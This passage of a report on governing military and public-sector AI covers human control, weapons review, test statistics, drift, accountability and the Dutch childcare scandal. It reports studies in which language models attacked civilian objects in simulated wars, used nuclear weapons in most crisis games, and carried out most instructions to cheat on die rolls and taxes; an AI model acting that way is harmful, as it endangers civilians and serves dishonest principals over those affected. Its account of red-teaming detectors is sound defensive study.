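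No human role fits if there isn't enough time for one careful check, or if the person can't get any information the system doesn't already have. Asking for approval anyway is worse than openly having no human approval, because it uses up seconds, reassures the public without good reason and, as van Diggelen and colleagues warn, can make the operator a scapegoat for a faulty design.

The best remedy is to give people more time to decide, through better sensors, more staff or fewer cases. If that isn't possible, people can decide earlier and restrict the machine to situations in which that decision still holds. The Dutch-built naval gun Goalkeeper can fire automatically, but navies use this mode against fast incoming missiles in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does little harm. Van Diggelen and colleagues call the conditions in which a system behaves acceptably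 its moral operational design domain. For some systems, no such conditions exist, so the only acceptable choice is not to use them.

A more ambitious proposal is to give the machine a model of human values beforehand. *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (2023) suggests this for saturation attacks, in which an enemy sends more weapons than defenders can handle one by one. The paper calls the approach promising but says it is still being heavily researched, so a base can't rely on it yet.

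Suppose 20 objects approach the base in example A at once. Checking each one would take ten operators, who would also have to avoid checking the same object twice. If the objects are drones much too small to carry a person, the commander could first confirm that no friendly or civil aircraft is in the area and then allow automatic fire at objects of that size for ten minutes. The commander would be making the moral decision in advance, but would only have to predict a short period. If the objects are large enough to carry people, the commander cannot do this. The state then has to close the air route, move the base, or accept that the system will hold fire on unchecked aircraft and that the base may be hit as a result.

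Public authorities rarely face such deadlines, but some claims are urgent. If an office can't check an application before the applicant's rent is due, it can pay first and check later. That will cost some money, but an applicant who is wrongly refused could be evicted.

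## Testing before use and monitoring afterwards

A system can have well-written requirements and a sensible human role but not behave as designed once built. Lawyers and officials can review the design, testers can run the system, and staff can monitor it in use. These checks find different faults, but none of them helps if the organisation goes ahead regardless of the results.

### Legal review of new weapons

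Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires state parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". This duty applies when they study, develop, acquire or adopt one. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires a similar review.

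A guide that the ICRC published in 2006 sets out the questions reviewers usually ask about a weapon. They first ask whether a treaty or customary law bans it outright. If not, they ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, and whether its users can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. Answering these questions nearly completes the review of a rifle, because the soldier applies distinction and proportionality with every shot. An autonomous weapon takes over part of what the soldier does, so reviewers also need to know how reliably it recognises targets in the places where the armed forces will use it. They can't learn this from a specification, so they need test results and an engineer who can explain them.

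The phrase "in some or all circumstances" lets reviewers attach conditions. In example A, the base-defence system, they could accept automatic fire at small drones while the airspace is otherwise empty, but rule it out against anything large enough to carry people.

Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results. Researchers know of regular review procedures in only a minority of states. Lawyers disagree about whether the article covers software that recommends targets, which is not itself a weapon but may count as part of a method of warfare. A state that reads the article narrowly can put a system like Lavender into service without a weapons review.

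### Testing and senior review in the United States

The Department of Defense requires realistic testing of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those, like example A, that may not need senior approval. Testers must try each weapon against an adaptive opponent that uses countermeasures, look for unexpected behaviour, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms. After software changes, they must test the weapon again to show that critical safety features still work. If an update adds a new operating state, they may also have to test the weapon in that state, and some changes can require retesting the whole system.

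Senior officials review weapons that need their approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, they verify that the design allows appropriate human judgement, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that test plans exist and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. In the second, they verify that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions, that trained operators can understand its interface, that the full legal review is complete, and that monitoring is in place to detect changes in the environment, the data or the way units use the weapon.

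The directive calls for testing standards that fit the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. It sets no maximum error rate and leaves others to develop minimum thresholds. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the testing rules.

Weapons can also avoid the senior review by being classified as semi-autonomous. If only procedure makes a weapon semi-autonomous, as with Anduril's Altius, its autonomous capability may get less scrutiny, although commanders must obtain approval before using that capability. The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous can be uncertain, as with the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which Just Security also discusses. Its maker says a human operator carries out its strikes, but a 2021 UN report described its use in Libya without a data link to an operator. The maker disputes that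 the drone acted autonomously there.

### Impact assessments for public authorities

Canada's federal government requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate an administrative decision about a member of the public, or an assessment that informs one. The Treasury Board, which oversees federal administration, introduced the requirement in 2019. Officials fill in a questionnaire about the project, the algorithm, the data and the effects on people's rights, health and income. Each answer earns points, and the total, as a percentage of the maximum, places the project at one of four impact levels.

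| Level | Score | Expected effects | Expert review | Who decides the case | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | None | Software may decide alone | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | At least one expert | Software may decide alone | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision | Head of the department |
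| IV | Above 75% | Very high, irreversible | At least two experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | A person makes the final decision | Treasury Board |

The level also determines how much notice, explanation and staff training the department must provide. At Levels III and IV, for example, it must have a contingency plan in case the system fails and explain every refusal of a benefit, even if the applicant doesn't ask. Departments must publish their results, so outsiders can dispute a rating.

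Because the score is a total, one grave effect may count for little if the other answers score low. The score also falls by 15% if the department earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards. A system that scored 55% would then drop from Level III to Level II, where no human has to make the final decision. Like the British rating of residual risk, this rewards a department for safeguards that nobody has yet shown to work. In 2024 a research team led by Joanna Redden listed about 300 uses of AI in the Canadian government, many times the number of assessments it had published. Not all of these uses required an assessment, since the rule exempts older systems and those that don't affect decisions about the public.

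In the European Union, Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The assessment must describe how and how often the body will use the system, who is likely to be affected and what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the body will do if harm occurs. In example B, the benefits office would have to say which claimants false alarms might harm most and where they can complain. It would also have to send the results to a national supervisory authority and update them when the facts change. The EU has postponed this duty to December 2027.

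Article 27 has no levels, and the office can proceed without the authority's approval. An office can complete either assessment without measuring its software's error rate. Canada separately requires departments to test their data for bias and monitor outcomes, and the EU requires providers of high-risk systems to test them. Without the results of those tests, an impact assessment is mostly prediction.

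### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers usually look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularized this "rule of three" in medicine in 1983. If no failure occurs in 300 trials, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1%. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure, which is why example A's acceptance test used 3,000 approaches by civil aircraft.

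A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. If the classifier labels one of the 3,000 aircraft hostile, the bound is 1.6 in 1,000, and the testers would need roughly 1,700 more flights without a failure to bring it back to 1 in 1,000. A supplier will often prefer to change something and retake the whole test. But a system that really fails once in 1,000 flights has a 5% chance of passing by luck each time, and is more likely than not to pass at least once in 14 attempts. The test report should therefore list every attempt. Even a good system that fails only once in 10,000 flights will fail the test about a quarter of the time.

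Testing for very rare and serious failures requires an impractical amount of data. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause no more deaths per mile than American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

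Armies can't send thousands of real airliners towards a missile battery either, so most of the approaches in example A would have to be simulated. Simulated approaches can easily fail to be independent of one another. If the testers generate 3,000 approaches by slightly altering 30 recorded flights, and the classifier treats all versions of a flight alike, they have in effect run only 30 trials and can claim only an error rate below 10%. Even 3,000 independent simulations only measure how the classifier handles simulated radar signals, so testers also need enough real flights to check that the simulator is accurate.

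### Adversaries and changed conditions

The rule of three assumes that the trials and the cases in use are random draws from the same pool, but an enemy doesn't choose at random. Suppose one flight profile in 10,000 makes the classifier in example A mistake an attacker for an airliner. A random sample of 3,000 profiles has a 74% chance of missing this weakness, but an enemy who discovers it can use it in every attack.

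Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes how engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, trained a system to detect people by having US Marines walk around it for several days. They then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. More trials with Marines walking normally would have improved the statistics but would not have revealed these failures.

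Testers therefore also need a separate team that tries to defeat the system. Because this team picks its own cases, its results can't be used to estimate a failure rate, and it is more useful to report what the team knew, how long it needed, and which tricks worked. If two people can defeat the system in an afternoon using a cardboard box, an enemy probably can too.

Conditions can also change without an enemy targeting the classifier. In example A, only 1,000 of the 3,000 test aircraft had a dead transponder. If wartime jamming hides the transponder signals of every airliner in the area, only those 1,000 trials are still relevant, and they support a claim of "below 3 in 1,000" instead of "below 1 in 1,000". If the jamming also distorts the radar picture, perhaps none of the trials are relevant.

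### A benchmark of language models in simulated crises

Accuracy tests work when each case has a correct answer. Planning a military campaign usually doesn't, so Drinkall measured whether language models respected some legal and moral limits, without deciding which plan was best. In the 2025 benchmark, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted as states in 90 crises across three regions, choosing actions turn by turn as the crisis developed. The four measures were:

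- the rate at which a model attacked civilian objects
- the rate at which it attacked dual-use objects, which serve both civilians and the military
- the average number of simulated civilian casualties that it was willing to accept
- the highest number that it was willing to accept.

All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. The average casualty value accepted was 28.4 for Llama and 17.6 for Gemini. Across all three models, the average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late turns. Testing each model on a single decision would have missed this increase.

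Ninety simulations are enough to reveal failures this frequent, but not to show that a model is safe. If each model had 30 runs, finding no breaches would support only the conclusion that its breach rate is below 10%. Drinkall also does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. The benchmark tested publicly available models without such adaptation.

These models are now old, and no one appears to have published results for newer ones on the same benchmark. The closest later evidence comes from Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who in February 2026 reported on 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. Those models are also no longer the latest, and Payne studied escalation, so his results don't show whether newer models attack fewer civilian objects.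 An army that wants to use a current model has to run such tests itself, with the version and instructions it will use.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam wanted Smart Check, its now-abandoned welfare software, to help it find more errors and fraud while investigating fewer people needlessly. The city also wanted to avoid another scandal like the one over childcare benefits. The journalists who reconstructed the project in 2025 had access to the city's data and documents.

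The developers trained the model on about 3,400 earlier investigations. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefit claims. The developers excluded nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid substitutes such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that shows how much each characteristic contributes to a score. The city hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the work. The project cost about half a million euros.

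The first model was biased against people without Dutch nationality even though it did not use nationality as an input, presumably because other characteristics were related to it. Reweighting the training data reduced this bias, and by the city's chosen measure, the model was then ready to try on real applications.

During the live pilot, which lasted about three months, the bias shifted against Dutch nationals and women. The journalists reported that the model also flagged more applications than caseworkers did, but was not clearly better at finding those that deserved investigation. The city returned the selection to caseworkers before the end of 2023.

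The reversal may have occurred because the model was trained on applications that caseworkers had chosen to investigate, which are not representative of all applications. Reweighting corrected the bias in that sample, but the correction may not have suited new applicants. Chance may also explain part of the difference, because a three-month pilot produces few wrong flags per group.

Critics of welfare algorithms can point out that the city did nearly everything experts recommend and still got an unfair system. Defenders can reply that testing worked, since the city discovered the problem in a pilot and stopped. Both are right, but testing worked because the city measured false alarms by group on live cases and was prepared to write off the money it had spent. Many organisations don't make those choices. Returning to caseworkers did not guarantee fairness either. The city should measure their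 selections in the same way, since they may also be biased.

### What auditors found in American agencies

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, published a report on 14 October 2026 about the Pentagon's efforts to use AI responsibly. It surveyed officials working on ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance data. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, most teams had taken at least first steps towards the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

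The figure of four out of ten can't be generalized to the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, because GAO selected the projects and some were at an early stage. Even a random sample of ten with this result would be compatible with anything from about 12% to 74% of all projects. The three answers about monitoring are still worrying, because a team that leaves monitoring until after deployment may find that it did not buy access to the necessary data. The tenets also have little legal force, because they come from a 2021 memo, which GAO's Alissa Czyz distinguished from a binding instruction. An armed system would also fall under Directive 3000.09, which does require monitoring.

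GAO's other findings cover the whole department. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan for responsible AI remained incomplete, according to Military Times. The office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February and did not expect to fill the others during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department said closer collaboration could have eased problems they had in that period. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing, but by 22 October it had done neither.

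In May 2025 Hegseth also cut the Pentagon's independent testing office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, by about half, to 46 people, saying it duplicated other work. Under Directive 3000.09, this office evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards for realistic testing.

Civilian agencies have this problem too. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 purchases at four agencies, including the Department of Veterans Affairs. None of the four systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases, because agency policy did not require it. One office may therefore learn that its contract lacked a right to test the software, while another signs a contract with the same omission. GAO also found that suppliers sometimes offered AI to agencies that had set no requirements for it. Without requirements, testers can measure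 such a product's accuracy but can't judge whether it is good enough.

Buyers can use contracts to require monitoring for the problems they care about. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes Pentagon guidance from October 2026 on language models. If the Pentagon notifies a supplier in writing of an output that may breach the government's rules on truthfulness and ideological neutrality, the supplier must respond within 15 business days. A contract could require a similar response when a system misidentifies a building, ideally with a much shorter deadline.

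### The case for speed

In a January 2026 speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". This is a serious argument, because soldiers can die while a defence that would have protected them is still being tested.

A memo Hegseth signed on 28 September applies the idea to defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Officials are to reuse test results from other services and issue interim approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. Lawyers should normally complete a weapon review within ten days of receiving the information they need. The department's announcement, in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend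 American Airspace Sovereignty*, states that the memo does not authorise breaking the law or compromising safety. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

A rough calculation for example A shows when the argument holds. Suppose three more months of testing would leave the base undefended, an attack would kill 20 people, and the system would stop any attack. If the chance of an attack is 2% a month, waiting would lead to 1.2 expected deaths (3 × 0.02 × 20). If fielding the system early adds a 1% chance of shooting down an airliner with 180 people aboard, it would lead to 1.8 expected deaths, so the base should wait. In a war with a 20% monthly chance of attack, waiting would lead to 12 expected deaths, so the base should field the system early. The base could also close the air route and use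 the system while testing continues, which is the kind of conditional approval the memo encourages.

The calculation requires an honest estimate of the added risk, which comes from testing. The memo may also tilt decisions towards approval, since an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force, while an interim approval can come before the longer-term documentation. Reusing another service's results is sensible for the same equipment in the same conditions. But the memo lets a service repeat a safety review only after a material change that creates new risk, and officials in a hurry may not count a move from a desert to a busy coast as such a change.

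In June, after NSPM-11 had ordered a quick update of Directive 3000.09, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth of a different danger. In a letter published by Senator Gallego's office (2026), he wrote that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into killing American troops or local civilians, so that host countries would restrict the use of their bases and airspace. If he is right, testing weapons against such manipulation also helps protect the military's ability to operate from those countries.

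GAO argues that careful practice need not slow the Pentagon down. Its October report links responsible methods with faster adoption, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. This is plausible for faults that testers find early, when they are easy to fix. It is less plausible for the last thousand trials before a system that already seems to work goes into service, when the Pentagon has to decide how much delay to accept for greater certainty.

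### Drift, updates and withdrawal

Drift means that an unaltered model becomes less accurate because the world has changed. In example B, wages, benefit rules and the way claimants fill in forms all change. About 27% of the software's 670 monthly flags are right, and chance alone will rarely move that figure by more than 5 percentage points. If overpayments became half as common, it would fall to 15%, and the office would notice within a month, provided caseworkers investigated the flags properly.

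Missed overpayments are much harder to monitor. The 9,330 unflagged files contain about 20 of them, so a random sample of 300 will more often than not contain none. By the rule of three, a sample with none shows only that fewer than 1% of unflagged files contain an overpayment, so there could still be as many as 93. Checking 300 files at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours a month. Over a year, however, the samples should find about 8 missed overpayments, enough for the office to suspect a problem if the true number has doubled.

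Example A's crew can monitor the classifier even if the base never fires. The system labels every aircraft that comes near, and the crew can later compare the labels with civil flight records. With 50 airliners passing each day, they gain 3,000 real cases in two months. They learn much less about missed attackers because attackers are rare, so they need exercises with friendly aircraft that imitate attacks.

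Every update to a model also weakens the earlier evidence, because the tests examined a different version. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same questions about prime numbers to two versions of GPT-4 in 2023. The March version answered 84% correctly and the June version 51%. Critics thought the model's way of answering had changed more than its ability, but either change harms an office that relies on the answers. The buyer should therefore specify the model version in the contract and retest before accepting a new one. The buyer should also keep some test cases secret, because a supplier who knows them can tune the model to pass.

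Once the postponed rules apply, European law will similarly require a provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system to reassess the system's conformity, unless it planned and documented the changes at the start. An office that has reason to think a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

"Reason to think" leaves room for delay, so an organisation should write down its grounds for withdrawal before its reputation depends on the system. In example B, the office could suspend the flags if fewer than 18% are right, because it had decided that inquiries are not worthwhile below that rate, or if one group's false-alarm rate exceeds the limit of 1.25 times the rate for other claimants. In example A, the base could stop relying on hostile labels if the system gives any civil aircraft a hostile label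 that no one can explain, if it receives an untested update, or if jamming takes it outside its tested conditions.

Withdrawing a system also requires a plan for doing its work. The benefits office can select files at random until the software passes a new test. The base can't go without air defence, so it needs another way to identify aircraft, such as a direct line to air traffic control. The crew has to practise using that method while the classifier still works.

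## Assigning responsibility and providing for appeal

Testing and monitoring reduce errors but never eliminate them, so before a system goes into service, its owner has to establish who will be responsible for a harmful decision and how the person harmed can contest it. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be held responsible for what certain machines do.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists when a machine causes harm and no person seems fairly to blame. The term comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, whose argument has four premises:

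1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator answers for using it and the manufacturer answers if it behaves differently.
3. A machine that learns during use changes its behaviour in ways that depend on its surroundings, so its manufacturer can't predict what it will do. If it learns by trial and error, mistakes are part of how it works.
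4. The operator often can't supervise it either, because it works too fast or has more information than a person.

Nobody, therefore, has enough control over some of the machine's acts to deserve blame for them. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting. Matthias thinks society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

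The third premise covers fewer systems than it seems to. Robodebt didn't learn from data, and the classifiers in examples A and B stay the same between tested updates. The classifiers' makers can't predict each output, but they know roughly how often the outputs are wrong. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't rule out any particular error, but a company that knowingly sells brakes that fail once in 1,000 stops is responsible for the crashes, even though nobody could have predicted which stop would fail.

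Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks whom to try for the crime. His argument runs as follows:

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Anything less treats enemies like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.
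2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong target, or if it has learned to make choices they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
3. The commander is not responsible if the weapon really chooses its own targets, because orders then influence what it does without determining it.
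4. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and a machine can't suffer.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. An army could make the commander responsible for everything, but it would then risk punishing someone for acts they did not control.

Sparrow's argument is about future machines that act on something like their own reasons. He concedes that existing weapons resemble artillery, where whoever orders the shot accepts the risk of a stray shell. He also concedes that requiring human approval would avoid the problem for a while. But he thinks a version of it returns when a fighter pilot relies on software to tell friend from foe. The crew of the base-defence system in example A is in a similar position.

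### Command, shared blame and institutional choice

Sparrow compares his robots to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to be responsible themselves. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison to argue against him. They have no doubt that Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, is responsible for killings by the children he abducted and armed. Entrusting a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it is negligent, and they argue that the same is true of entrusting it to a robot that isn't competent.

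Simpson and Müller explain who is to blame when an engineered system fails. A bridge's tolerance level specifies the loads and weather it must withstand. If the bridge collapses under conditions it should have withstood, at least one of the engineer, the regulator and the user is responsible. If a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years destroys it, perhaps nobody is responsible, because building it stronger would have wasted money needed elsewhere. They consider the maker of a drug with a rare and known side effect responsible for the harm, but not necessarily blameworthy.

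This is the most useful reply to Sparrow because it places responsibility at the point where someone accepts a risk. In example A, the ministry accepted a classifier that might label up to 1 in 1,000 civil aircraft hostile. If the base shoots down an airliner, investigators need the record of all the classifier's labels, because one error doesn't show whether it was performing within that tolerance. If the classifier was within tolerance, the engineers may have done nothing wrong, but the ministry still has to justify the tolerance it chose.

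One military reply is that the commander is always responsible. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that any gap in responsibility results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". A ship's captain who is asleep when her crew causes a collision loses her post, because command includes building a crew that acts well without her. By the same logic, a commander who can't explain when a system is reliable should not authorise it to kill.

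A commander can lose a post without being guilty of a crime. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to act. That rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and a machine can't commit one. A commander who uses a well-tested weapon in good faith has probably committed no crime if it kills civilians by mistake. Military discipline can therefore fill a gap in responsibility that criminal law leaves.

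Others would spread responsibility among several people. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the chain of command can already do this. Santoro, writing for the Modern War Institute, would hold engineers and buyers to the standards of negligence that military justice already applies to soldiers. The danger is that many people may each take a step that looks reasonable by itself, and nobody feels responsible for the result.

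Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest the opposite, a "blank check" in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about fairness, since the person agreed to it. But if that person can't stop the deployment, the army has only appointed a scapegoat. The role makes sense for someone who can refuse to field the weapon.

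### Crumple zones and ethics sinks

In practice, people usually find someone to blame, but often the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility for a failure can fall on a human who had little control over the automated system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

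One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light on the control panel showed only that the command to close the valve had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. A presidential commission found that their actions had turned an incident into a serious accident, but it traced those actions to poor training, confusing procedures and the design of the control room. The Patriot crews who approved wrong labels had also acted as they were trained to.

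Anyone who traces a decision to a human should also ask, before assigning blame, whether that person had the information, time and authority to act differently. If three aircraft approach the base in example A and the only operator has time to check two, the officer who decided that one operator was enough should answer for what happens to the third.

Public offices that use AI can also obscure who is responsible for a decision. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call this an ethics sink: people treat a system as though it could be responsible, which hides the fact that no human is answering for the decision. A clerk creates a small ethics sink by telling a claimant "the computer decided." Blaming the software has no effect because nobody can usefully punish it. Schmitz and Bryson argue that ethics sinks result from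 how people design the technology and the institution, so designers can avoid them. They want clear and just lines of human accountability, staff who can verify the system's outputs, and no AI that weakens either the lawful execution of policy or the long-term stability of the state.

Schmitz and Bryson claim that people in a bureaucracy can always verify a system's output, because they can check it without understanding the mechanism. If software highlights where two documents disagree, for example, anyone can read the documents. This is too optimistic about risk scores. An official who sees that a claimant has a 70% chance of having been overpaid has nothing to compare the figure with, and has to investigate the claim itself. Schmitz and Bryson argue more convincingly that an office loses a protection when it replaces staff with software, because officials with differing moral convictions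 question instructions and blow the whistle.

### Delegation and dishonesty

Experiments suggest that people behave worse when they can delegate without specifying what they want done. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had 597 Americans watch ten die rolls and report the results. Participants earned one cent for reporting a 1 and six cents for reporting a 6, and they could lie. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to do it.

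| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | about 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose one of three data sets to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were similar. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong, because people who turn a dial towards profit never have to tell the program to lie.

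The figure for the dial needs some caution because the dial's layout may explain part of the drop. The researchers counted only one of its seven settings as honest, so a person choosing at random would have looked dishonest six times out of seven. The stakes were also tiny, at most 60 cents.

The researchers then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, which went to human agents and to language models. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those meant for people and those meant for machines. Across this study and a similar one on tax evasion, humans carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money, while the models carried out roughly 60% to 95%. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of each instruction, worked best against cheating.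 With only a general reminder about fairness, most of the models still cheated on the die rolls. The models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

The participants in these experiments did not run benefits offices, but a minister who demands a certain amount of savings or a commander who demands a certain number of targets is also setting a dial. Köbis and colleagues suggest avoiding interfaces that let people claim ignorance of how the machine will interpret their instructions. In example B, the benefits office, the software should ask the head of the office how many wrongful stops are acceptable for each overpayment recovered, rather than offer a slider marked "recover more". It should also show the expected number of wrongful stops per month and store the answer under that person's name.

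### Owners and records

Each design choice therefore needs a named owner with the power to change it. In example A, a register would show who selected the training flights, who set the relative weight of the two errors, who accepted the test results, who decided that one operator was enough, and who chose to hold fire on unchecked aircraft. Each entry should include what the owner knew, which alternatives they rejected, and who objected. Officers change posts every few years, so a successor must either sign for the choice or change it.

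The system also has to record each decision. Suppose that in wartime the classifier wrongly labels an airliner with a dead transponder hostile. The record might look like this:

| Seconds after detection | Stored entry | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Raw radar data, transponder signals, number of other aircraft waiting | Whether the data were sound and how busy the operator was |
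| 3 | Recording of the radio warning | Whether the pilot could tell that it was meant for him |
| 12 | Label "hostile", classifier version, date of its last test, current threat level and who set it | Whether the version was approved and the threat level justified |
| 12–22 | Flight plans and track history that the operator opened, as they appeared on the screen | What the operator could have known |
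| 23 | Operator's finding ("climbing in the air corridor, probably civil") and decision to hold fire | The operator's own reason |
| 27 | Pilot's reply | Whether the finding was right |
| Next day | Identity confirmed from civil flight records, error added to the classifier's total | Whether the classifier is still within its tolerance |

A poor log would contain only the label, the operator's name and the time of the click. If the operator approved a launch, the log would show only that a human was in the loop, much as the light at Three Mile Island showed only that a valve had been signaled to close. Such a log would harm the operator, because it would document their part in a failure and omit everyone else's. The fuller record also shows the workload and the threat level, which other people chose. The inquiry into the Vincennes disaster could correct the crew's account only because the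 ship had recorded the airliner climbing.

Records must also be protected from people who would be embarrassed by them. The system can add to each entry a short code calculated from the previous one, so that any later change breaks the chain of codes, and immediately send a copy to an office outside the chain of command. Filler favours tamper-resistant logs but warns that traceability is not accountability. Even a perfect log has no effect unless someone has the duty to read it and the authority to act on it.

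Operators who know that the system logs which screens they open may open every screen for a second without reading any. Exercises with planted errors are a better test of whether operators check what they are shown. Managers should not use the log to rank staff by speed, since that would recreate the time pressure the log is meant to reveal.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. Offices that use these systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months is too short if an objection can take longer than that to decide, as it did in the Netherlands.

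### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents a childcare benefit in advance, based on their estimated income and hours of care, and settles the amount afterwards. For the poorest families, the benefit covers nearly the whole cost, up to a maximum hourly rate. In 2013, after news reports about Bulgarian gangs claiming benefits fraudulently, politicians demanded tougher checks from the authority.

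The tax authority then introduced a model trained on earlier correct and incorrect applications to give new ones a risk score. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no information about why a score was high, so they could not check the basis for it.

One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Foreigners living lawfully in the country can also receive the benefit, and in 2020 the data protection authority found that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the tax authority had kept second-nationality records on about 1.4 million Dutch citizens without needing them, and had used nationality to search for organised fraud. In one case, the tax authority looked up about 6,000 Ghanaian applicants because of suspicions about fewer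 than 200 people with Ghanaian nationality. The tax authority was fined €2.75 million.

The model was only one cause of the scandal. A separate team investigated childcare agencies it suspected of fraud, and the tax authority stopped payments to parents who used them. In 2017 the National Ombudsman examined one such case, in which 232 families had lost their benefit before anyone established that they had done anything wrong.

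A strict reading of the law then turned small errors into ruinous debts. Parents had to pay part of the childcare fee themselves. If they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the tax authority reclaimed the benefit for the whole year. A parent with fees of €10,000, a benefit of €9,000 and receipts for only €800 of the remaining €1,000 could owe €9,000 over a missing €200. The authority also classed many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, often on little evidence, and denied them an affordable repayment plan.

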